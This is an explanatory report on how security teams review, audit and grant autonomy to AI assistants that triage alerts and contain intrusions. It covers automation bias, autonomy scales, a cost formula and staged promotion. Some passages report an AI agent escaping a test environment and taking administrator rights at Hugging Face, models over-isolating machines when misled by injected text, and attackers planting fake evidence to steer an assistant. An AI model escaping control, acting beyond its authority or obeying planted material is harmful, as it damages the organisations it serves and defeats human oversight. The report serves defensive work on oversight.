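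If this pattern holds in a SOC, a short product demonstration could make a new user less careful, especially if the presenter praises the assistant's accuracy. It may well not hold there, because the participants were members of the public who had no logs to search and no jobs at risk. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the literature is inconclusive on whether inexperience, mental workload and trust consistently contribute to automation bias. Several of the practitioners' seven factors are therefore plausible explanations that still need testing with analysts.

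### What helps and what it costs

#### Asking less often

Most ways of improving review take more of the reviewer's time, so a team with 200 requests a shift has to reduce that number first. If the team cuts it to 30, a reviewer can finish in an hour and a half at 3 minutes per request, or in five hours at 10 minutes per request.

Software can reject requests that break a fixed limit before anyone sees them. It can also combine related requests, so that an intrusion like the one at the NCSA leads to one decision about the server instead of a thousand. To reduce the number of reviews further, the team has to let some actions run without approval, preferably those where mistakes do little harm and people notice them quickly.

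The argument for this remedy is mostly arithmetic. Nobody examines the exempt actions in advance, so the team has to audit them afterward and keep the list of exemptions up to date. The 30 requests that still need review will also be harder on average, so 3 minutes may no longer be enough.

#### Judging before seeing the verdict

An analyst can record her own judgement before the assistant's verdict appears. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of step, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, reduces over-reliance. This remedy has the best experimental support of those here, although the evidence comes from AI-assisted decisions in general rather than from SOCs.

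If an analyst investigates for 15 minutes before looking at the assistant's draft, the assistant saves her no time. A quicker method is to show her the records the assistant collected but hide its conclusion until she chooses between harmless, malicious and unclear. If this adds a minute to each of 30 requests in a shift, it adds half an hour in total. Her judgement is then only partly independent, because the assistant chose the records.

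The extra step also produces useful data. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counted how often people changed their first triage judgement after reading an AI explanation. A team that records both judgements can do the same, and later work out how many changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

#### Showing contrary evidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose that each alert show the analyst the one check that could prove the assistant wrong, though they don't test the idea. For the finance laptop, the screen might read, "The IT department installed a backup program on this machine on Monday. Check whether the server belongs to the program's supplier."

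According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to one change record makes checking that easy, while another paragraph of argument probably doesn't. Thurner and colleagues interviewed an engineer who warned that a model can argue persuasively even when it is wrong. This applies equally to the model's objections.

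At 30 seconds a request, reading the objections would take 15 minutes for 30 requests and 100 minutes for 200. A second model can supply the objections, but Tsegai and colleagues could not establish that their Adversary improved the results. If every request carries a weak objection, reviewers will soon stop reading them.

#### Planting test cases

A team can add requests it knows are wrong to the review queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls such exercises reliance drills, and many organisations already send fake phishing emails to their staff for a similar reason. Because the team knows the right answer to each planted request, it can measure how often reviewers catch errors, which an approval rate doesn't show. Planting requests doesn't by itself make reviewers more careful, though feedback after each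 one might.

Twenty planted cases at 3 minutes each take an hour of a reviewer's time. If she refuses 15 of them, her true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%, so the team should combine results from several reviewers before drawing conclusions. The planted cases should include wrong dismissals as well as wrong isolations. The software must also prevent approved tests from taking effect and reveal each test immediately after the decision. Otherwise, a reviewer may mistake a real attack for a test.

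Over-reliance would not matter if models never made errors, as one engineer argued in the interviews, but reviewers get little practice at finding errors when a model makes few of them. Planted cases may therefore become more useful as the assistant improves.

A SOC could use old tickets to run a smaller version of the phishing trial described earlier and measure how seeing the agent's verdict affects analysts. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each with a queue of 25 emails that experts had already classified. One group received the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another received them in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not see the verdicts. The third received them in that same order and saw each verdict, with a short reason and information about the agent's accuracy. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of seeing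 what the agent decided.

#### Adding a second reviewer

One practitioner in the interviews cited the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a new playbook before release. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong requests independently, both miss 16%. But two people who read the same summary tend to make the same mistake, and if the second also sees that the first has approved, the share they both miss could stay close to 40%. Each may also check less carefully knowing that the other is checking, much as analysts may feel less accountable when they share a decision with a model.

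Having two people review each of 200 requests would take 20 hours of work per shift. Having a second person review just ten requests with serious consequences would add half an hour. The second review is most likely to help if that person starts from the original records and doesn't know the first person's answer.

### Loss of skill among junior analysts

A competent reviewer has usually handled many alerts by hand, and junior analysts traditionally get this practice in triage. If an assistant takes over triage, they lose that practice. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared the likely result to people's fading ability to read a paper map, and expected the problem to get worse until a SOC could no longer work without its models.

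This is also a prediction, but it has some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. While the Companion was down for maintenance in the university SOC, three analysts asked when it would be back, which shows that they valued it but not that they had lost any skill.

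Some evidence points the other way, though all of it comes from users' own reports. A security chief said that new staff learn much faster with an assistant that writes training material and tests them on it. In another practitioner's SOC, juniors put their questions to a searchable knowledge base, which leaves senior staff more time for other work. The effect on learning probably depends on whether the junior analyst still has to form a judgement. An analyst who asks a model what a command does and then decides whether it looks malicious is still practising, unlike one who files the model's finished draft.

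A team can keep some of the practice by giving juniors a share of tickets to do without the assistant. In the earlier example, a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand and 5.5 minutes on average with the assistant, so doing one in ten by hand raises the overall average to about 6.5 minutes. The team also gets verdicts that the assistant could not have influenced, and people who can carry on when the model is unavailable or refuses a task.

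### Who answers for an approved mistake

A security chief in the interviews asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a language model makes a mistake. The chief added that a customer whose files an attacker has encrypted will want somebody to answer for it and won't care about the technology. The practitioners got little guidance from the law. One European analyst was convinced that no regulations applied, while a European engineer thought regulations could stop automation altogether.

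A team can assign internal responsibility according to what each person could control, whatever the contracts say. Suppose an analyst approves the isolation of a computer listed on her screen as an office laptop, but the device register is out of date and the computer controls a furnace. If she had no way to discover this from the screen, the main responsibility lies with whoever maintains the register and whoever let the assistant rely on it. If a warning was one click away and she had ten minutes to check, she shares the responsibility. If she had 200 requests to clear that night, the manager who set the workload is responsible for her lack of time.

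Blaming whoever clicked Approve is simple, but it lets an organisation shift its own responsibility onto its reviewers. Analysts who expect that blame may reject any action they are unsure about, which delays the containment of real threats. Removing personal responsibility altogether would probably be just as bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and the practitioners expected people to check less when they feel less accountable.

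A team needs to know what the reviewer had in front of her to divide responsibility fairly after an incident. The log should record the request as it appeared on her screen, the records she opened, the time she took, the number of requests waiting, and the name of the person who approved the policy. Such a log also makes it possible to monitor analysts closely. Banstola and colleagues withheld the Companion's logs from the SOC's managers, and a team that wants honest refusals may need a similar rule that allows access only after an incident.

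## How much autonomy to give

An autonomy level describes how much an assistant may decide and do in a task before a person gets involved. If the assistant concludes at 02:11 that the finance laptop is sending out stolen files, it could wait for an analyst's approval, isolate the laptop unless somebody objects, or isolate it and report afterwards. The limits on its tools are separate and determine what it can do even with approval.

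### Levels of autonomy

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) describes the best-known scheme, which has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives them limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells people afterwards.

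The paper also divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of autonomy for each. An assistant might gather all the records on the finance laptop by itself but need approval to disconnect it.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts a similar scale from the standard for self-driving cars.

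| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | An analyst resets a password on its advice |
| 2 | Prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | It asks before isolating an important server |
| 3 | Acts within defined tasks while people supervise | It removes phishing emails and isolates infected computers |
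| 4 | Runs most of the work while people set policy and audit | It contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

They also give a formula for autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If K is the task's complexity, R its risk, T the analysts' trust in the system, and a and b are weights, then

autonomy = 1 − (aK + bR)(1 − T).

A serious flaw in the formula is that high trust can outweigh even the maximum risk. Suppose isolating a domain controller has a complexity of 0.4 and the maximum risk of 1, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.9, autonomy comes to 0.93, which falls in the range for level 4. With full trust, risk drops out of the formula. Because trust depends partly on how well the system explains itself, a fluent assistant could be allowed to take the most damaging actions. A team can avoid this by setting a maximum level for each action that no amount of trust can raise.

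Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, replace the levels with four roles:

- An Assistant (levels 1 to 2) recommends and summarises but never acts.
- An Auto-Pilot (levels 2 to 3) carries out predefined actions in high-volume work where little is at stake.
- A Companion (levels 3 to 4) reasons alongside the analyst on tasks that need interpretation.
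- An Operator (level 4 and above) decides and acts by itself within the authority people have delegated to it.

The university SOC's Companion would be an Assistant in this scheme, because it could only read. Each role combines the difficulty of the work with the freedom to act, but harder work doesn't always come with more freedom. An AI in the scheme's Companion role may discuss a complicated intrusion with an analyst without changing anything, while an Auto-Pilot, which ranks lower, blocks hundreds of addresses a day. Yaich and colleagues have not yet tested the roles in working SOCs.

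### A separate level for each task

A single autonomy level for a whole product will be too strict for some tasks or too loose for others. If the assistant has to ask before every log search, it saves no time. If it can isolate a domain controller without asking, one mistake could stop the organisation's work. Yaich and colleagues list 29 SOC functions and note that the right level can change even between phases of one task. Mohsin and colleagues suggest an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an address known to be malicious, but 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

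For the finance laptop, a team might choose these levels:

| Task | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs and registers | Act alone | A bad search mostly wastes computing time |
| Dismiss the alert | Act alone only on alert types where the team has measured the miss rate | Nobody may look at the alert again |
| Isolate the laptop at night | Act, then wake an analyst | The owner is asleep and a thief may be copying files |
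| Isolate a domain controller | Ask | A mistake could stop everyone from logging in |

Teams can easily give an AI assistant too much autonomy to dismiss alerts, because closing a ticket doesn't visibly change anything. In Mohsin and colleagues' framework, AI systems start dismissing false alarms automatically at level 2, when they still have to ask before isolating an important server. The framework has analysts check the dismissed alerts, but a busy team will be tempted to drop that check because it uses some of the time the dismissals saved.

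### The case for acting alone

The argument for letting an assistant contain an intrusion without approval depends on four premises: attacks move faster than people can respond, delay causes damage, the assistant is reliable enough, and the team can undo any mistakes it makes. If any premise is false for a particular action, the argument fails for that action.

#### Attacks outrun people

The security vendor Rapid7 claims that AI attackers have made manual detection obsolete. It argues that human intruders pause between stages, which gives defenders time to step in, whereas an AI agent runs the stages together. ZeroHunt, a security website, gives a second-hand account from another vendor, Sysdig, of an AI agent that copied a database's structure and its table of credentials in 113 seconds over eight parallel connections. No on-call analyst would have read the alert in time. But the same agent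 had waited 48 minutes between obtaining credentials and first using the victim's cloud services, long enough for a person to respond. Both vendors sell detection products.

The Hugging Face intrusion is much better documented. The company published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the main events.

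| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, during the escape from OpenAI's test environment |
| Saturday 11 July, 19:53 | The agent takes full control of one of Hugging Face's machines |
| Saturday 11 July, 21:23 | It connects that machine to the company's private network |
| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives it administrator rights on several clusters (groups of servers) |
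| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access |

The agent took 7,677 actions on the Saturday, more than five a minute, so nobody could have reviewed them one by one. But an analyst who got a call at 19:53 would have had nearly three hours before the agent gained administrator rights. The agent then kept those rights for more than 39 hours. It took only 1,135 actions on the Friday, so the pauses that Rapid7 describes have not disappeared.

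Hugging Face says its AI triage detected the attack by connecting separate signals in its security data. The detection apparently came late, since the company's disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week", after the weekend in which the agent spread. Summaries of the later technical report differ on the cause. According to noze, several tools raised signals but nothing combined them. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a commentator's blog post, reports that the AI system did combine them but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, the warning did not get the urgency it deserved.

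Letting the system act alone would probably not have helped, because a system that had not rated the alert as urgent would have had no reason to isolate anything. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. None of the measures in its disclosure authorizes a model to contain an intrusion. The company does argue that defenders need AI to keep pace, and it used AI analysis to match the attacker's speed once people were working on the case.

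Waiting half an hour for an analyst's approval would also add little to the delay in most breaches. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by IBM, which sells security services, that organisations took an average of 204 days to notice a breach and another 73 to contain it.

The premise may become stronger as attackers' models improve. Tech Trenches reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated 32-step attack. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. For now, some stages of an attack happen too fast for people to respond, but an earlier stage often gives them time.

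#### Delay does damage

Delay clearly mattered at Hugging Face, where the agent spent its last day copying data out, securing continued access and removing traces. According to noze, it reached five datasets containing solutions to security tests but did not affect customers' models or packages.

The damage could have been much greater. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who found that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had the same access for 39 hours.

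Faster containment helps only while the attacker has something left to do. In Sysdig's example, isolating the database after 113 seconds would not have recovered the stolen credentials. Containment would have been useful during the 48-minute gap, when the evidence was probably weaker.

#### The assistant is reliable enough

Recent models are better at identifying threats than at holding back from acting. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, a test published in February 2026 in which four models responded to incidents while an attacker tried to mislead them with injected text. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, and it acted at the fourth step, before it had gathered evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat,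 but they also took containment action against harmless targets. Newer models may be more restrained, but a team would have to test them to find out.

An assistant can be much more reliable on some types of alerts. SANS recommends decoys, such as fake accounts and servers that no employee has a reason to use, because AI attackers can't easily distinguish them from real ones. If someone logs in with a decoy account, an attack is very likely. The early probes at Hugging Face were each too weak to trigger an escalation, so a decoy might have given a clear signal sooner. Alerts from decoys are therefore good candidates for automatic containment, as long as the team's own scanners and testers avoid the decoys.

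#### The team can undo mistakes

A team can usually reconnect a laptop before its owner notices, but some actions have irreversible consequences. The Hugging Face case also suggests that the most valuable action may be one of the riskier ones. The stolen credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared, and a configuration error had given it administrator rights. Disabling its account would probably have slowed the attacker more than isolating any one machine, but it might also have stopped every legitimate program that used the connector.

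### The case for asking first

People who want an analyst to approve each action also assume, among other things, that analysts know things the assistant doesn't, as with the students' Cloudflare tunnels. The team as a whole often does, but the analyst on call at 02:11 may not, for example because they have never worked with the finance department.

Adding a person may not improve a decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, summarised by Yaich and colleagues, found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. If the assistant is better than the analyst at recognising one kind of attack, her review may make the result worse. However, the experiments came from many fields, and few SOCs know whether the analyst or the assistant is better at each task. Yaich and colleagues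 also cite evidence that people and AI systems can do better together than either alone when they divide the work according to their strengths, which is another argument for setting autonomy levels task by task.

Requiring approval also assumes that someone is available to give it. If a team has no night shift and requires approval for every action, the assistant can't contain an overnight attack until morning. Such a team needs either an on-call analyst or a short list of actions the assistant may take without approval.

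The strongest reason for human control is that an attacker can try to steer the assistant into harmful containment. The evidence at Hugging Face contained decoy activity, and SANS reports that it also included test code resembling rootkits, which are malware that hides deep in a system. An assistant that treated such material as real might isolate healthy machines, and an intruder could plant it to make the assistant shut down the payroll servers. An analyst might also be fooled, but she makes decisions one at a time and may wonder why so many machines seem infected. This risk is a good reason to require approval for important systems, but a weaker one for laptops, where a rate limit already restricts the damage.

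### Calculating when to act and when to ask

Neither argument holds for every action, so a team has to compare the possible losses. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, C the harm the action does if the activity was innocent, D the extra damage a real attack does while the request waits, and r the cost of the reviewer's time.

If the assistant acts alone, its mistakes cost (1 − p)C on average. If it asks a reviewer who always decides correctly, the team pays r every time and loses D whenever the attack is real, an average of pD + r. Acting alone is better when

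(1 − p)C < pD + r.

Suppose the probability that a machine is compromised is p = 0.7, the delay from asking first causes D = $5,000 of damage if it is compromised, and asking costs r = $20. The expected cost of asking is then 0.7 × $5,000 + $20 = $3,520. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, the expected cost of acting alone is 0.3 × $200 = $60, so the assistant should act. If wrongly isolating a domain controller costs $500,000, the expected cost of acting alone is $150,000, so the assistant should ask. The two options have the same expected cost when C, the cost of wrongly isolating a machine, is about $11,700.

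D depends on how long the request waits. If the $5,000 of damage builds up steadily over the 29-minute wait in the earlier example, a reviewer who answers in five minutes reduces it to about $860. The break-even cost then falls to about $2,100, so Hugging Face's faster alerting also reduces the need for autonomy. If nobody answers for seven hours, the break-even cost rises to about $169,000. The same action may therefore warrant a higher autonomy level at night than during office hours.

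#### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Reviewers under pressure approve some requests they should refuse. If a reviewer approves half of the wrong actions, asking costs another 0.5(1 − p)C.

| Target | Act alone | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who approves half of the wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $60 | $3,520 | $3,550 |
| Domain controller | $150,000 | $3,520 | $78,520 |

The break-even cost doubles to about $23,500. Asking is still better for the domain controller, but with an expected cost of $78,520, it is hardly safe. The team should look for a less disruptive action, such as blocking only the suspicious traffic, or add a second reviewer who starts from the original records.

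The formula compares acting with and without review but omits the option of not acting, which makes it misleading when reviewers are poor. The worse the reviewer, the more the formula favours autonomy. A reviewer who approves everything adds only delay, so acting alone would always come out ahead, even for the domain controller. If leaving the controller connected during a real attack would cost L, isolating it without review is worthwhile only when 0.7L is more than $150,000, or when L is more than about $214,000. The formula also omits correct requests that a reviewer refuses, which would raise the cost of asking.

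#### A wrong estimate of p

The probability is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. With the same D and r, the assistant should act alone when p is above these values:

| Cost of a wrong action | Act alone when p is above |
|---|---|
| $200 | 3.5% |
| $10,000 | 66.5% |
| $500,000 | 99.0% |

The right choice for the laptop is the same whether the true probability is 50% or 90%. For the $10,000 action, an assistant that reports 70% when the true probability is 60% makes the wrong choice. Acting on the domain controller requires a probability above 99%, and a team would need hundreds of past cases to check whether a model's "99%" is accurate.

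A bad enough estimate of p leads to the wrong choice even for the laptop. By the earlier estimate, fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts that AIDA escalated from a queue of 50,000 a day would be real. At p = 0.008, acting alone costs about $198 per alert and asking costs $60. An assistant that assigned a 70% probability to all of those escalated alerts would isolate hundreds of uncompromised machines a day, unless a rate limit stopped it. The team should therefore calculate p from its own records as the share of past alerts of that type and score that turned out to be attacks.

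### Earning autonomy in stages

A new assistant has no such record, so it should start with little autonomy and gain more as evidence accumulates. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that begins by monitoring passively and takes an active role once the team has confirmed its accuracy. For a SOC's assistant, there could be four stages:

1. In a silent trial, the assistant investigates live alerts but analysts don't see its verdicts. The team compares the two sets of verdicts afterwards. Agreement is better evidence here than it was in the university study, because the assistant can't have influenced the analysts.
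2. The assistant then makes proposals, and analysts decide. The team records which ones they change and why.
3. Next, it acts unless somebody vetoes the action within a set time, for example five minutes. This is level 6 on the scale from 2000. It works only while somebody is watching. At 02:11 in an empty office, it amounts to acting alone five minutes late.
4. Finally, it acts alone and people audit the results.

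Promotion should apply to one type of alert and one action at a time. The triage rules that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse on one type of alert than on the others, so an assistant with a good average may still be dangerously unreliable on one type. An assistant might reach the fourth stage for isolating laptops after a decoy alert while it is still making proposals about unusual data transfers. Some actions, such as isolating a domain controller, may never move beyond proposals.

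The team should also decide when to reduce the assistant's autonomy, and write those rules before anything goes wrong. If the assistant misses an attack, it could go back to only proposing actions for that type of alert until someone finds the cause. After a change of model, it should go back to the silent trial, because its track record comes from the old model and the new one may be less restrained, as in the GPT-6.1 Astra tests. New instructions or tools can also change its behaviour. Replaying old tickets can shorten the new trial, and a team that uses a cloud model should ask the provider to give notice before replacing it.

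Some researchers would also give the assistant more autonomy when analysts are busier. Yaich and colleagues describe a framework by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that adjusted autonomy to workload and reduced self-reported fatigue by 30% in triage exercises. In a real SOC, an attacker could exploit this by setting off a flood of false alarms, which would give the assistant more freedom when analysts had the least time to supervise it. It would be safer for the assistant to search more when the workload is heavy, but to keep its authority to dismiss alerts or contain threats unchanged.

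### What an audit can establish

Suppose analysts re-examine 300 randomly chosen alerts that the assistant closed and find no errors. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of closures are wrong, provided the analysts would recognise an error.

Finding no wrong closures in a sample of 300 is weak evidence that an assistant catches attacks. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, a sample of 300 will usually contain none, so an assistant that closed every alert without reading it would pass this audit about 97% of the time. In a queue of 50,000 alerts a day, an error rate of 1% would allow about 500 wrong closures. Only about five of those alerts would come from attacks, so the assistant could miss all five and still have an error rate below 1%.

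To measure the miss rate, the team has to plant attacks among the ordinary alerts. If the assistant catches all of 300 varied planted attacks, the same calculation puts its miss rate on attacks of that kind below about 1%. Testers can use an intruder's techniques on dedicated machines, which also tests whether the detection rules raise an alert. Replaying old attack logs takes less work but doesn't test the detection rules. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a similar proposal for security controls in general, which uses artificial events to reveal silent failures and introduces changes gradually.

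Planted attacks cover only the techniques the testers thought of, so the team still needs random audits. At three minutes each, auditing 300 closures of one type of alert takes 15 hours, which is manageable for a few types. Auditing 40 types would take 600 hours, so a team should start with the types that produce the most work.

Wrong isolations are easier to notice than wrong dismissals because the laptop's owner will complain, but isolations are rarer. A team that isolates three laptops a week would need almost two years to reach 300 isolations. After ten weeks without a mistake, it would have 30 cases and could only conclude that the error rate was below about 10%. That is acceptable for laptops, where a mistake costs $200, but much too high for domain controllers.

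### What teams allow in practice

Security software already acts to contain some attacks without human approval, under conditions that people choose in advance. Yaich and colleagues note that many organisations use intrusion prevention systems that automatically isolate compromised computers, and that SOAR software may run prepared responses without human involvement. The NCSA has long blocked addresses automatically.

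Teams appear to give language models less freedom to change systems. The university's Companion was read-only, and at Hugging Face a model sorted the signals while the security team cut the network access. In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, most practitioners preferred help with triage to full automation. Crowley's survey figures on AI use don't show how many teams let it act alone.

The phishing agent in the trial described earlier closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. These few examples suggest that teams may be letting language models dismiss alerts before letting them isolate laptops, even though wrong dismissals are harder to notice than wrong isolations.
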